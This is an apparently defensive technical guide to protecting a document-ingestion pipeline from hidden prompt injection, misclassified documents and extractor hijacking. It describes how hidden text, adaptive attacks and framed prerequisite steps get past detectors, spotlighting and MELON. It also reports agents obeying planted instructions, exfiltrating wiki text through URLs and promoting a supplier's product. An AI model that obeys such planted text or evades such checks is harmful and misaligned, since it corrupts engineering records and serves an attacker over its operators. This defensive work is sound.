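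*PhantomLint* (2025) reports that, in a test on 119 real PDFs and web pages, its detector found the hidden instruction in every affected document and flagged none of the others. This is encouraging, though most of those documents came from searches for well-known attack phrases. The detector may also find only part of an instruction. That is enough to justify holding the file, but removing only the detected text and ingesting the rest would be unsafe.

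Hidden text can introduce a false value without containing an instruction, and a model may use that value even after flagging something odd. In *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote*, Howard (2026) gave Claude and Codex an algebra quiz with five ordinary problems on the page and a sixth only in the PDF's text layer. Both pointed out that the sixth problem wasn't on the page, then solved it anyway. Howard ran each model only once on that file, so the result shows only that this can happen. Whether an extractor obeys a hidden command is a separate question, but it is safer to decide what counts as part of the document before passing it to the extractor.

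### Cleaning web pages

Teams usually strip hidden content from web clippings. Sanitising removes elements that the page's styling hides or moves off the screen, along with risky attributes. Unicode normalisation replaces look-alike characters with standard ones, and teams often also remove zero-width characters.

*Hidden-in-Plain-Text* (Guo and Wei, 2026) measured both on 6,200 synthetic pages in the style of social media, using ordinary RAG. Its attack success rate is the share of questions for which the model followed a planted instruction.

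| Where the instruction was | No defence | Sanitising | Normalising | All defences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden page elements | 34.0% | 12.3% | 33.1% | 5.0% |
| Off-screen text | 30.1% | 9.8% | 29.3% | 4.6% |
| Image descriptions | 27.8% | 11.1% | 27.0% | 4.8% |
| Screen-reader labels | 9.6% | 9.3% | 9.4% | 5.1% |
| Zero-width characters | 23.2% | 23.0% | 7.8% | 4.2% |
| Average | 24.9% | 13.1% | 21.3% | 4.7% |

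Each treatment works on the tricks it was designed for and has almost no effect on the others, so it makes sense to use both. The last column shows the combined effect of cleaning and a rule, applied long after conversion, that the answering model must cite a passage for every sentence.

Guo and Wei then tried 2,350 real web pages with attacks rewritten to get around defences. Sanitising cut the success rate from 28.9% to 15.8%, and all the defences together cut it to 5.4%. In their main test, about half of the attacks that survived were visible instructions in the body of the page, which sanitising cannot remove. Another 31% used disguised characters inside code samples, where normalisation can miss them. A team that ingests software documentation should test code samples separately.

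Sanitising added only 31 milliseconds to a typical one-second query, and normalising added 5. Together they slightly reduced the share of questions the system could answer, by about two percentage points.

Normalisation can also change values in engineering text. NFKC, the standard form that Guo and Wei used, converts superscript digit characters to ordinary digits, so "10⁵ Pa" (100,000 pascals) becomes "105 Pa". It's safer to remove zero-width characters from the text that the extractor reads, and to run full normalisation only on a second copy used for detecting attacks.

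### Rebuilding the visible page

Li proposes Prism, a different approach for Office files. It uses the file's markup to work out what a person would see, and gives the model only that text. It leaves out hidden text, applies number formats, and includes any header or footer that the main text links to. Where the result depends on page layout, as with floating text boxes, Prism uses two separate programs to turn the page into images. A vision-language model, which reads images as well as text, transcribes both images. If the two transcriptions agree, Prism uses the text; otherwise, it flags the region.

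Prism undid all five attacks and restored the 80 psi footer. Li then made 28 more attack files. The three models gave a wrong answer in all 84 trials when they read markitdown's text, and in none when they read Prism's. Li wrote both the defence and the attack files, and chose kinds of attack that Prism's rules cover. The result therefore shows that the rules work, but it's weak evidence about attacks nobody has thought of yet.

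Prism's markup rules don't yet cover chart text or printed headers in Excel, or PowerPoint slide content. They also missed text half a point high. Li's tests don't include stale formula results, and testing for those would need software that recalculates the sheet.

A team also has to decide whether to always use the visible version. Excel may show 80 where the cell stores 79.6, and the stored number may be better for a calculation. An image description, which Prism treats as hidden, may be the only text that explains a technical drawing. A team could reasonably keep hidden text and stored values in a separate field, labelled as such, and require an engineer's approval before the pipeline takes design values from it.

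### Choosing a method

| Method | Lost 80 psi footer | Hidden line in the bulletin | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strip hidden content | Still missing | Often removed | 31 ms per query, on web pages |
| Rebuild the page from markup | Restored | Removed, in Word and Excel | 0.5 ms per file |
| Render and read the image | Restored if legible | Removed if truly invisible | 12 s per Office file, over 20 s per PDF |
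| Compare two routes and hold | Held if one route keeps it | Held if one route omits it | Both routes, plus a person's time |

For Word and Excel, rebuilding from markup is the best first choice. It deals with both lost and hidden text, and Prism's markup rules ran far faster than markitdown, which took 63 milliseconds per file. Li estimates that 21% of Word documents, 4% of spreadsheets and nearly all presentations will still need the slow image step. For a thousand Word manuals, that step would take about 42 minutes.

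These studies include no equivalent of Prism for PDFs, so rendering is the strongest option. Rendering time matters less here than in a chat product, where someone is waiting for an answer, because ingestion reads each file once, often overnight. At 20 seconds each, 5,000 PDFs would take one machine about 28 hours, which seems reasonable for documents that set pressure limits. For less important material, a team can run the fast scanner first and render only the files it flags.

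Rendering works only if the pipeline applies it to every page. Liu and Ming found that Gemini's web chat resisted all 25 mechanisms in documents of 1, 40 and 80 pages. At 120 pages, a length many equipment manuals exceed, 21 of the 25 succeeded. They suspect that the service had switched to ordinary text extraction to save money, and it gave the user no sign of the change.

Reading from an image can also introduce errors, such as a misread digit or a lost decimal point in a poor scan. Rendering programs can display the same file differently, and one of the two that Li used got the budget cell's number format wrong. For important values, comparing the image reading with the converted text is therefore better than trusting either alone.

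When two conversions of a file are compared to check for errors, they need to work in different ways. Liu and colleagues point out that agreement between converters shows only that they read the file alike, and all eight of their spreadsheet tools gave the same stale result. It is much more informative to compare ordinary conversion with text read from an image of the document, or with a version rebuilt from its markup.

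People will stop using such a check if it raises too many false alarms. When Li used Prism to check the output of another converter, Prism flagged 5 of 193 harmless files (2.6%), and several of those had real differences, such as text outside the slide. Li kept the number low partly by ignoring whole lines that had only moved. With that setting, the check can miss a slide attack in which each text box forms its own line. An engineering team could also reduce false alarms by comparing only numbers, their units and the equipment names beside them. The check would then hold a file that had lost "80 psi" but not one that had lost only a page number.

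The reviewer of a held file needs to see the page image next to the converted text, with the differences marked. A reviewer who opens only the manual will see 80 psi in the footer, think everything looks correct, and probably approve it again.

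## Checking what kind of document has arrived

Revision B of the P-101 manual is a genuine file that converts cleanly, so the checks described so far can let it through. A pipeline needs a content-type guard to avoid recording that revision's 100 psi limit as current. The guard decides what kind of content has arrived and what the pipeline may extract from it, or holds the content for review.

### Format, kind and status

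Teams often confuse three labels:

- **File format** is how a file stores its content, such as PDF, Word or JSON (a text format for structured data). The byte-level check before conversion settles this.
- **Document kind** is what the document is for. It may be a specification, a proposal, a meeting note, a test file, an example or a file of instructions for AI agents.
- **Status** is the document's standing: draft, approved, superseded or withdrawn.

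Knowing one of a document's labels is little help in working out the others. The file with the 800 psi test value and the live settings of the pump's control software may both be JSON. Revisions B and C are both PDF manuals and differ only in status. The UK BIM Framework's *Guidance Part C* (2020), which explains how construction projects should manage files under the ISO 19650 standards, uses separate codes for status, revision and classification.

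Status is the hardest label to read from a document, partly because status words are ambiguous. A document-control procedure from the engineering site Red-Bag defines "approved" as authorised for issue, and a company can issue a document only for information or comments. So a proposal to raise P-101's limit could carry a genuine approval signature.

Status codes are clearer, but only if you know which scheme they belong to. Autodesk's *Status Codes* lists S3 as suitable for review and comment, A1 as authorised and accepted, and B1 as partly signed off, with comments outstanding. BIMfix's *Ever wondered where those ISO Status Codes* (2025) traces the S codes to a UK annex. Outside that annex, the ISO series names only four states: work in progress, shared, published and archived. A guard needs a separate lookup table for each scheme its suppliers use.

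Status can also depend on who is using the document. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Configuration Management* (2016) replaced a 2003 edition, but two of the department's own orders still required the 2003 edition when the new one came out. Contractors whose contracts included those orders had to follow the old edition unless the department agreed otherwise. Similarly, revision B might still be the correct manual for older P-101 pumps that nobody has refitted. The record should therefore state which equipment a revision applies to, since a "superseded" label alone would leave this out.

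Finally, a file can't show that it is the latest version, because nobody updates old copies when a new version comes out. CPCCo's *Engineering Documentation Preparation and Control* (2025), a procedure from a contractor at the Hanford nuclear site, has a header instructing readers to check before each use that their copy is current. The guard has to make the same check in the company's document-control register.

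The register can be wrong too. ABS Group's *Out-of-date Documents Used* describes an acid spill when workers opened a pipe they had isolated using the official current drawings. Someone had connected an acid stream to the line three months earlier, but the organisation was six months behind on updating its drawings. A guard that checked the register would have accepted those drawings.

### How a true sentence becomes a false claim

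A document's kind and status add an unwritten condition to each of its sentences. In revision B, "maximum pressure 100 psi" means the limit was 100 psi while revision B was in force. In the test file, 800 psi is a value the program should reject. An extractor that reads a chunk from the middle of either file can miss the condition and record (P-101, has maximum pressure, 100 psi) or (P-101, has maximum pressure, 800 psi). Each number appears in its source passage, so comparing the claim with that passage won't reveal the error.

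Splitting a document into chunks makes misclassification more likely. For example, a chunk from page 40 of revision B won't include a "superseded" stamp on the cover. The pipeline should attach the document's kind, revision and status to every chunk.

Systems that search the original documents have the same problem. *VersionRAG* (2025) gives the example of a question about a function in version 15.14.0 of Node.js, the JavaScript runtime. Plain retrieval also returns nearly identical passages from versions 14.21.3 and 16.20.2, and version 16.20.2 marks the function as deprecated. *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) reports that VersionRAG's design, which stores the relations between versions, answered 90% of test questions correctly, against 58% for plain retrieval. The gain depends on someone having recorded the versions correctly.

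Software repositories produce several errors of this kind:

- **A sample configuration becomes the production settings.** Many projects include a file called `.env.example`, which shows developers what settings the software needs. Developers usually keep the real settings file out of the repository because it contains passwords, so the extractor sees only the sample. If the sample for the pump's monitoring software has a placeholder alarm pressure of 500 psi, the graph may record that as the plant's alarm setting.
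- **A rejected design record becomes a decision.** Software teams often write short files called architecture decision records (ADRs). One might begin "Status: rejected" and continue "We will remove the high-pressure alarm on P-101". The team keeps the file because the reasons may be useful later. A pipeline that assumes every such record describes a decision will record that the alarm is gone.
- **An agent instruction file becomes a description of the system.** A file called `AGENTS.md` gives instructions to AI coding agents. "Use 50 psi for P-101 in all examples" is a legitimate instruction to a coding agent, but it is no evidence about the pump.

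### Quoted instructions and live ones

Suppose the company discovers the hidden line in the supplier's bulletin, and its security team writes a report that quotes it as evidence. Only in the bulletin is the line an instruction for a model to follow, but a detector that looks just for suspicious wording will flag both documents.

*PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) measured how often injection detectors make this mistake, using 1,472 harmless prompts about subjects such as security, system prompts and model behaviour. Of these, 872 came from public collections of chats and instructions, and 600 came from a set written to be especially confusing. The best detector had an F1 score of 0.988 on an ordinary test. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and is high only when a detector finds most attacks and raises few false alarms. The same detector still flagged 31% of the public prompts and 48% of the purpose-written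 ones.

A list of keywords and patterns caught only 3.5% of the attacks in the ordinary test, yet flagged 23% of the harmless prompts. Meta's PromptGuard 2 caught more of the attacks, but still only 37%, and flagged 15% of the harmless prompts.

Shire and Kim also tried every alarm threshold for the three detectors they had trained. No threshold kept F1 at 0.95 or above while flagging 10% or fewer of the public prompts. In one training run of the best detector, 32% of all the harmless prompts received an attack score of at least 0.9, and 63% scored 0.1 or less. Few scores fell in between, so moving the threshold changes little.

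These rates are for prompts chosen to cause trouble, so they can't be used to estimate how many ordinary documents a detector would flag. But engineering documents contain a lot of text that looks like an instruction. A pump manual consists largely of orders such as "close the suction valve before starting". *Securing AI Agents Against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) reports false alarms on 5.7% of harmless retrieved passages, mostly instruction-like text such as documentation of system commands. *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling* (2026) reports that, in a sample of its detector's false alarms, 30% were technical instructions and 26% were discussions of security or software platforms.

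Shire and Kim trained the detector on harmless examples, which almost eliminated false alarms on the purpose-written prompts but left many on the public ones. They didn't try training on examples from the same kind of source as the public prompts, which might work better. A team that trains the detector on its own security reports should therefore test it on reports from other authors.

Exempting security reports from detection would be a mistake, because an attacker could then present a live instruction as a quotation in a fake report. Comparing the visible and converted text gives better evidence than the wording does, because a genuine report shows the quoted line to its readers, while the bulletin hides it. But an attacker can also write a live instruction in plain view, so a reviewer still needs to check matches in visible text.

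A genuine security report can still lead to a wrong value in the graph. The quoted line contains the false pressure limit, and the extractor could record that number even if it doesn't follow the instruction. The pipeline should therefore take no equipment values from security reports.

### The guard as a procedure

People can check a small set of documents by hand. *Application Of Large Language Models For The Extraction Of Information* (2025) checked whether its initial 58 PDFs were up to date before using them in a question-answering system about particle accelerators. *BLUEPRINT Rebuilding a Legacy* (2026) started from 558,926 unlabelled files, far too many to check by hand. Its drawings also came from sites with different conventions, so a rule that finds the revision number on one site's drawings may fail on another's.

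For collections of that size, the guard can work as follows:

1. **Apply fixed rules.** Ordinary code looks up the file in the document-control register to get its registered kind, revision and status. It separately reads the folder path and the title block, which is the panel on a drawing or cover page that gives the document number, revision and approvals.
2. **Ask a model for the kind.** The model chooses from a closed list of labels, each with a one-sentence description, or answers "unknown". It receives the opening page, the headings and passages from the middle and end.
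3. **Compare the evidence.** If the register, path, title block and model disagree about the kind, or if the title block and register disagree about the revision, the document goes into quarantine.
4. **Look up the permitted claims.** Code limits what the extractor may write to the graph, according to the document's kind and status.
5. **Quarantine the rest.** This includes every document that the model labels "unknown", and every document with no confirmed status when its kind needs one.

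Revision B would pass the comparison in step 3, since the register, the path and the model all identify it as a manual. But step 1 showed that revision C is current, so the pipeline stores 100 psi only as a historical value. The test file has no entry in the register, but its folder and the model's answer both indicate test data. It needs no approval status, because the pipeline takes no equipment values from test files.

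The order and strictness of the steps matter. kardo_core, a published code library for sorting a project's documents, also combines fixed rules with a model and has an "unknown" label. It applies its rules to the file extension, then the name, then the path, and each rule has a preset confidence. It calls the model only when that confidence is 0.70 or lower, and sends it only the first 500 bytes of the document.

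This is a sensible way to organise a project folder cheaply, but it would make a poor guard. Its code would treat the P-101 examples like this:

- If the 800 psi test file is JSON, its extension alone makes it a configuration file with 0.95 confidence, and the model never sees it.
- `.env.example` becomes a configuration file with 0.85 confidence. The library has no separate label for samples.
- Any Markdown file whose name starts with `adr-` becomes a decision record with 0.95 confidence. There is no field for whether the team accepted the decision.
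- If the test file is plain text in a folder called `test`, the rule labels it a technical specification with 0.50 confidence and consults the model. If the model answers "unknown", the library keeps the specification label.

The last rule is the most important to reverse. When the model can't identify a document, a guard should hold the document rather than fall back on a weak guess from its path. If the model reports a known label with confidence below 0.60, the library also raises that confidence to 0.60, which hides the cases a reviewer should see.

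Antunes, Schmith and colleagues (2026) note in *Narrow Decision Models* that a prompted language model's choice can depend on the order and names of the options. As a simple precaution, the guard can ask twice, with the labels in a different order the second time, and treat a changed answer as "unknown". Antunes and colleagues built a smaller classifier whose result doesn't depend on the order of the labels. It also scores each label's fit separately, so choosing "none of these" depends less on which other labels are in the list.

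### What the pipeline may take from each kind

| Kind and status | Permitted claims | Never extract |
|---|---|---|
| Specification or manual, approved and current | Design values, with the equipment they apply to | Values for other equipment |
| Specification or manual, superseded | Historical values, with their revision | Current values |
| Draft or proposal | Who proposed what | Design values |
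| Design record, accepted | The decision and its reasons | Proof that anyone carried it out |
| Design record, rejected | The option considered and why the team rejected it | Any statement that the system works that way |
| Meeting note | Who agreed to do what | Design values |
| Test file | What the test checks | Equipment values |
| Sample configuration | Names of settings and their formats | The settings' values |
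| Agent instruction file | That the file exists | Everything else |
| Security report | The affected product, versions and fix | Quoted instructions and equipment values |
| Unknown kind or status | Nothing, until a reviewer decides | Everything |

These permissions come on top of the source's trust level, so design values from a supplier's approved manual still need an engineer's agreement.

The table keeps useful material that an accept-or-reject rule would lose. For example, an engineer may well want to know why the team rejected the plan to remove the alarm. The table works less well for documents that contain several kinds of content, such as a meeting note with an approved data sheet attached, or a manual with an example calculation that uses invented pressures. The guard should split off attachments and classify them separately. It can also pass each chunk of a manual to the extractor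 with its section heading to help identify examples, but the extractor may still treat the values in an example without a heading as real.

### How an attacker can forge the cues

A file's author controls nearly everything the guard reads in it. A supplier can name a file `P-101_specification_approved.pdf`, copy the title block from a genuine manual, type a status code such as A1 and write in the style of a specification. None of this requires an instruction to a model. The author can also put the convincing text in the opening lines, the only part that a classifier like kardo_core's reads.

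Several matching cues may therefore be no better evidence than one. The file name, the title block and the model's reading may all indicate an approved specification only because the same person wrote the file name, the title block and the text the model read. The guard needs at least one source of evidence that the author can't edit, such as the document-control register.

llm_wiki, a published code library for maintaining a wiki, shows how easily software can accept an author's label. It reads a page's type from the front matter, a block of fields that the author puts at the top of the page. If a page has no front matter, the library adds a warning but still counts the page as validated, and it can then save the page automatically. An attacker can get a page through by inventing a type or by leaving the block out. A guard should hold both pages.

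A genuine document number is also easy to copy onto a false bulletin, so for controlled documents the guard should check that the file's hash matches a hash listed under that number in the manifest. Uploaders should be barred from editing the register as well as the manifest.

The pipeline can let the text of a document lower that document's status but not raise it. The word "draft" on the cover is enough to stop the pipeline treating the document as approved, but the word "approved" doesn't raise its status. A document also can't lower the status of another one. If the false bulletin says that it replaces revision C, only document control can confirm that, and the rules for replacing old claims apply after it does.

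Records from honest companies can still disagree. The UK BIM Framework says that construction software has no standard way to pass these codes between systems, so staff often re-enter them by hand for each file. A mismatch is more likely to be a typing error than an attack, and the guard's message to the reviewer should show which two values differ.

### How accurate are language-model classifiers?

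The available results are about telling one kind of document from another, mostly outside engineering. None of the studies below measures whether a model can tell a draft from an approved engineering document, or a superseded revision from a current one. A limited search found no 2025 or 2026 study that does.

*DocHRL* (2026) tested models on RVL-CDIP, a standard collection of scanned business documents. Without any training for the task, Gemini 2.5 Flash classified 76.7% of documents correctly and GPT-4o-mini 71.4%. The study's own system gathers more evidence when a page is ambiguous. It classified every email, questionnaire and résumé correctly, but gathered more evidence than average for presentations, forms and scientific reports, and engineering collections contain many forms and reports.

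Training on examples helps a lot. *Rule-Based Reinforcement Learning for Document Image Classification with Vision Language Models* (2025) describes an earlier test in which GPT-4 classified 61.8% of documents from the same collection correctly from their text, and 69.9% when it also had the page images. A smaller model, Mistral, improved from 45.4% to 83.4% after training on 1,600 labelled examples.

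Average accuracy can hide large differences between kinds of document. *Security Document Classification with a Fine-Tuned Local Large Language Model* (2026) tested models on 500 documents from six sources that its own model, Beam, had not seen. The table gives the percentage of documents each model classified correctly.

| Source | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 | Beam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
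| Software vulnerability records | 51.0 | 98.0 | 97.0 | 100.0 |
| NIST documents | 88.8 | 92.5 | 91.2 | 100.0 |
| Medical samples | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 82.0 |
| Personal data | 65.0 | 71.2 | 63.7 | 100.0 |
| Phishing messages | 28.3 | 55.0 | 45.0 | 100.0 |
| Enron emails | 47.5 | 87.5 | 77.5 | 83.8 |
| All 500 | 65.8 | 86.4 | 82.0 | 93.8 |

GPT-5 classified every medical sample correctly but fewer than a third of the phishing messages. Beam had the best average but did worst on medical samples. A team can't infer from a good average that a classifier recognises rejected design records, especially if the test contained few of them.

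Unfamiliar kinds of document are also a problem. *Build, Borrow, or Just Fine-Tune?* (2026) had models label descriptions of violent attacks by type, with "Unknown" as one of the options. Gemini 3 Flash reached an F1 of 0.95 on bombings, about the same as models trained for the task. On "Unknown", the three models named in the study that lacked this training scored between 0.03 and 0.09, while the trained ones scored 0.61 and 0.65. The descriptions were short, and "Unknown" meant an unclear attack type rather than a missing label, but the result is still a good reason to doubt that adding the word "unknown" to a prompt will make a model use it well.

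In the closest test of a working classifier, Antunes and colleagues trained one on 28 types of legal filing. It agreed with the language model already in production on 91.2% of documents it had not seen in training. Because this score measures agreement, copying the production model's mistakes counts as success. On rare types, F1 fell to 0.75. The classifier caught only 58% of documents whose types were outside the training set.

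Most of the general-purpose models in these tests are now more than a year old, and current ones may well be better at recognising kinds of document. But even a better model can't identify a document's status when the file doesn't contain the necessary information. For example, it can't tell from revision B alone that document control issued revision C last week.

### What the error rates mean for the graph

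Suppose a company ingests 10,000 documents, of which 200 are drafts, superseded revisions, test files or other non-authoritative documents. Its guard detects 95% of these 200 and wrongly flags 3% of the other 9,800.

The guard flags 190 of the 200 documents it should flag and misses 10. It also wrongly flags 294 of the 9,800 authoritative documents, so reviewers receive 484 documents, of which only 39% are real problems. At five minutes each, the reviews take about 40 hours. If the extractor takes 25 claims from each missed document, 250 claims enter the graph with the wrong status.

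Those rates are optimistic for kinds of document that were not in the classifier's training data. Antunes and colleagues found that only 58% of unfamiliar legal filings were caught. At that rate, the classifier would miss 84 of the 200 documents and let in 2,100 such claims.

The guard could be stricter. The second row of this table uses invented rates for a lower alarm threshold.

| Setting | Documents for review | Documents missed | Claims with the wrong status |
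|---|---|---|---|
| 95% detection, 3% false alarms | 484 | 10 | 250 |
| 99% detection, 15% false alarms | 1,668 | 2 | 50 |

The stricter setting catches eight more documents but requires 1,184 more reviews, or 148 for each additional document caught. If a review costs $20, the stricter setting is worthwhile only when missing a document costs more than about $2,960 on average. Missing a pump manual could easily cost that much, though missing an old office newsletter is unlikely to.

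### Setting the threshold by cost

The same reasoning gives a threshold for a single document. Let *p* be the probability that it is not authoritative, *R* the cost of a review, including the delay, and *M* the cost of wrongly admitting it. Admitting the document costs *p* × *M* on average, and holding it costs *R*. If reviewers are reliable, the guard should hold the document when

*p* > *R* / *M*.

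If a review again costs $20 and a wrong paint colour costs $100 to fix, the guard should hold the document when *p* is above 20%. If a wrong pressure limit costs $20,000 on average, the threshold falls to 0.1%. In the example collection, 2% of documents are not authoritative, so a classifier would need very strong evidence to bring *p* below 0.1% for a pump manual. In practice, nearly every document that sets a pressure limit therefore needs either a confirmed entry in the document-control register or a human review.

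A document can contain both low-stakes and high-stakes claims, so it is better to set the threshold by type of claim than for the whole document. If a manual has a 5% chance of being out of date, the pipeline could admit the paint colour it lists and hold the pressure limit for review. Reviewers then spend their time on the values that matter, and engineers can use the rest of the manual while they wait.

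The formula depends on calibrated probabilities, meaning that about 80% of the answers given a probability of 0.8 are right. A language model's statement that it is "95% confident" is not necessarily calibrated. The team has to compare the scores with the correct labels on its own documents, separately for each important document type.

A random sample is a poor way to measure how well non-authoritative documents are detected when they are rare. Among 500 documents drawn at random from the example collection, only about 10 would be non-authoritative, and missing one of them would change the measured detection rate by 10 percentage points. It's better to measure detection on a few hundred known drafts, superseded revisions, rejected records and test files, and false alarms on a random sample of authoritative documents. With 200 non-authoritative examples, a measured detection rate of 95% would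 still be uncertain by about three percentage points either way.

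## Extracting facts from text that may contain instructions

The extractor reads a document after the guard has set what the pipeline may take from it. Suppose the hidden line in the supplier's first bulletin, an instruction to record P-101's limit as 800 psi, has survived conversion. The extractor receives that line in the same prompt as the developer's task.

### Why a model can mistake text for its task

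Before each call, software joins the developer's instructions and the chunk into one sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Special markers show where each part begins. The model then writes its output one token at a time, and everything in the sequence can influence each choice. Training makes the model tend to give more weight to the developer's part, but no separate component checks who wrote an instruction before the model acts on it.

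A database can avoid a similar problem by parsing a command before inserting the user's text, so the text never becomes part of the command. A language model can't work this way, because it has to interpret the text to extract facts from it.

The boundary between facts and instructions is also unclear in principle, because some sentences should change how the model reads the rest of a document. If a manual contains the line "All pressures are in bar unless stated otherwise", a good extractor applies it to every table. An injected line about how to record a pump's limit can look much the same.

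*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that exploited this. The model's task was to judge whether a text was positive or negative. The planted text redefined the terms of that task, and the model classified the text as spam or normal instead. A detector built to identify hijacked tasks did not flag the attack.

### What an obeyed instruction can change

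An extractor that obeys the bulletin's hidden line can corrupt the graph in several ways:

- **Suppressing a claim.** The extractor leaves out a warning that the pump's seals fail above 60 °C. Nobody reviewing the new claims will see anything wrong.
- **Altering a value.** The extractor records 800 psi where the text says 80.
- **Inventing a relation.** The extractor records that P-101 can replace pump P-205, and an agent looking for a spare follows the link.
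- **Changing the document's label.** If the extractor also reports the document's kind or status, it can call the bulletin an approved specification, which may then set design values.

The last of these is easy to prevent. Code should copy the label from the guard's decision and ignore whatever the extractor reports.

An extractor that has no tools and reads one chunk per call can corrupt only the claims from that chunk, as long as only ordinary code processes its output. In GraphRAG, however, the output also goes to models that merge descriptions and write community reports. If the extractor copies the hidden line into a pump's description, those models will read it too.

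An LLM-wiki agent can do much more damage, because it revises many pages for each new source. An instruction in the bulletin could make it edit pages about other pumps, or the conventions file it follows when adding later sources. If the agent can also open web addresses, the instruction could make it send text from an internal page to the attacker by opening an address on the attacker's server with that text included in the address.

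The agent also reads the bulletin before it edits anything, which helps the attacker. *AGENTSYS* (Wen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect on AgentDojo, a standard test for agents that use tools. In tasks with four tool calls and no defence, an attack succeeded 60.5% of the time when the instruction arrived with the first result. Success fell to 15.4% for the second result, 5.9% for the third and zero for the fourth. Wen and colleagues attribute this to the instruction staying in the agent's working text, which the agent rereads before every later decision.

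An agent can also favor a supplier without misusing a tool or recording a wrong number. In *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a provider controlled only the text that accompanied its own product. The text changed no facts and gave the agent no new permissions, but it still led a GPT-5 assistant to promote the product. The share of users who chose the product rose by an average of 77, 47 and 34 percentage points in the three test environments. The users were other language models, so these figures don't predict how engineers would behave. But a supplier's text could plausibly bias a wiki's pump comparison in the same way, and checking the page's numbers would not reveal the bias.

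### Testing against an attacker who adapts

Many published defences look excellent because their developers tested them on a fixed list of attacks. In an adaptive test, the attacker sees whether each attempt worked and revises the next one.

Nasr and colleagues ran adaptive attacks on 12 published defences, some against prompt injection and others against users trying to obtain harmful answers. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) reports a similar result from Zhan and colleagues, who got past all eight injection defences they tried, with success rates above 50%.

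The gap between fixed and adaptive attacks isn't always so wide. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) tested several defences using Qwen3-4B, a small open model. The most successful fixed attack on each defence worked 21.7% of the time on average, and the most successful adaptive attack worked 41.8% of the time.

A supplier who tries out attacks on a private copy of the software can adapt in the same way, but has to guess which model the customer uses. Results from adaptive attacks are therefore the safer guide for documents from someone with a motive to target the company. Fixed tests are more useful for judging the risk from generic instructions in web clippings.

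A limited search found no published test of prompt injection on an extractor that writes to a knowledge graph. In most of the tests below, an attack succeeds when an agent makes a tool call that the attacker wanted. These tests show how easily each defence breaks, but not how likely an extractor is to record 800 psi.

### Marking the untrusted text

The easiest defence is to change the prompt. Spotlighting puts special markers around part of the prompt so that the model can tell trusted text from the rest. Prompt sandwiching repeats the task instructions after the document, in case the model is no longer following them.

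Nasr and colleagues measured success rates as low as 1% for AgentDojo's fixed attacks against spotlighting and sandwiching, but their adaptive attack succeeded more than 95% of the time against both. Participants in a public competition also found 265 successful attacks on spotlighting and 178 on sandwiching. One successful attack presented the attacker's task as a step the model had to finish before doing the user's, so repeating the user's task gave no protection.

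Marking is still worthwhile because it adds almost no overhead and should help the extractor identify where a benign document starts and ends. Software should generate a new marker for each call so that a supplier can't write the closing marker into a bulletin. But using markers doesn't justify loosening any other check.

### Models trained to rank instructions

Developers can also train a model to follow its assigned task and ignore instructions in the data. The older results are poor. One such model, MetaSecAlign, had a reported attack success rate of 2% on AgentDojo's fixed attacks, but Nasr and colleagues raised the rate to 96%. They also broke StruQ, a training method, in every case they tried.

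Newer models resist prompt injection better, but they differ greatly from one another. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande et al., 2026) tested seven models on 100 invented tasks. In each task, the model had already used tools for a user, and the last tool result contained text planted by the attacker. The attack succeeded if the model then called an unrelated tool with almost exactly the details the attacker wanted. Sixteen attacking agents, all running on Gemini 4 Argon, shared notes and had up to 320 attempts in total.

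| Model under attack | Tasks resisted after 150 attempts | Tasks resisted after all attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 31% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 3% | 1% |
| Kimi K3 | 5% | 1% |
| GLM-5.3 | 1% | 1% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 1% | 1% |

Kurakin and colleagues chose harmless actions as the attacker's goals in this test, such as logging someone's blood pressure, so that a model couldn't pass just by recognising a dangerous request. This makes the test more relevant to extraction, since writing 800 in a pressure field doesn't look dangerous either.

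The attacker's strength also matters. When weaker models ran the attack, Gemini 4 Argon resisted it in at least 96% of tasks through 150 attempts. Researchers at one company built both the test and the most robust model, and they switched off the defences that normally surround Gemini. In a separate test with those defences on, a modest attack of 25 attempts against Gemini 3.6 Flash succeeded in 6 of 80 AgentDojo tasks. The tasks, the attacker and the number of attempts all differed, so the low figure doesn't show how much the defences contributed.

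The bottom three models in the table have openly available weights, so a company can run them on its own machines and keep confidential drawings in-house. However, the open models tested here were much easier to hijack. A team that needs a local model should put more effort into the checks outside the model.

### Injection detectors

Nasr and colleagues tested four injection detectors against an attacker who could see each detector's verdict and confidence score. The attack succeeded more than 90% of the time against Protect AI, PromptGuard and Google's Model Armor, and 71% against PIGuard.

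Many of the successful attack texts looked like ordinary workplace procedure, so a detector sensitive enough to catch them would also flag many harmless documents. Nasr and colleagues still recommend detectors as one limited layer of defense because they stop unsophisticated attacks. In an ingestion pipeline, detectors are therefore most useful on web clippings and tickets, where a false alarm does little harm.

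MELON, a defence for agents, detects injected instructions from the agent's behaviour instead of the text's wording. It runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a request to summarise the tool results. If the agent makes the same tool call in both runs, the call was probably caused by the text rather than the user's request. Nasr and colleagues' attack succeeded 76% of the time without using knowledge of MELON. It succeeded 95% of the time when the attacker knew how MELON worked and wrote text that did not trigger the call in the second run.

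### A fixed schema and quoted evidence

Ordinary code can't mistake an instruction in the text for its task, which is a strong reason to put checks in code. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes more than 20,000 adaptive attacks on nine defensive set-ups, all trying to extract secrets from a model. Every set-up that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. Only the set-up that checked each response in application code succeeded, letting no secret through in 15,000 attacks.

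That result doesn't transfer fully to extraction. In a test about secrets, the code can have a list of the exact strings to block. When a bulletin about a new pump arrives, the code has no true limit to compare the claim against, so it can check only whether the claim has the right form and appears in the text.

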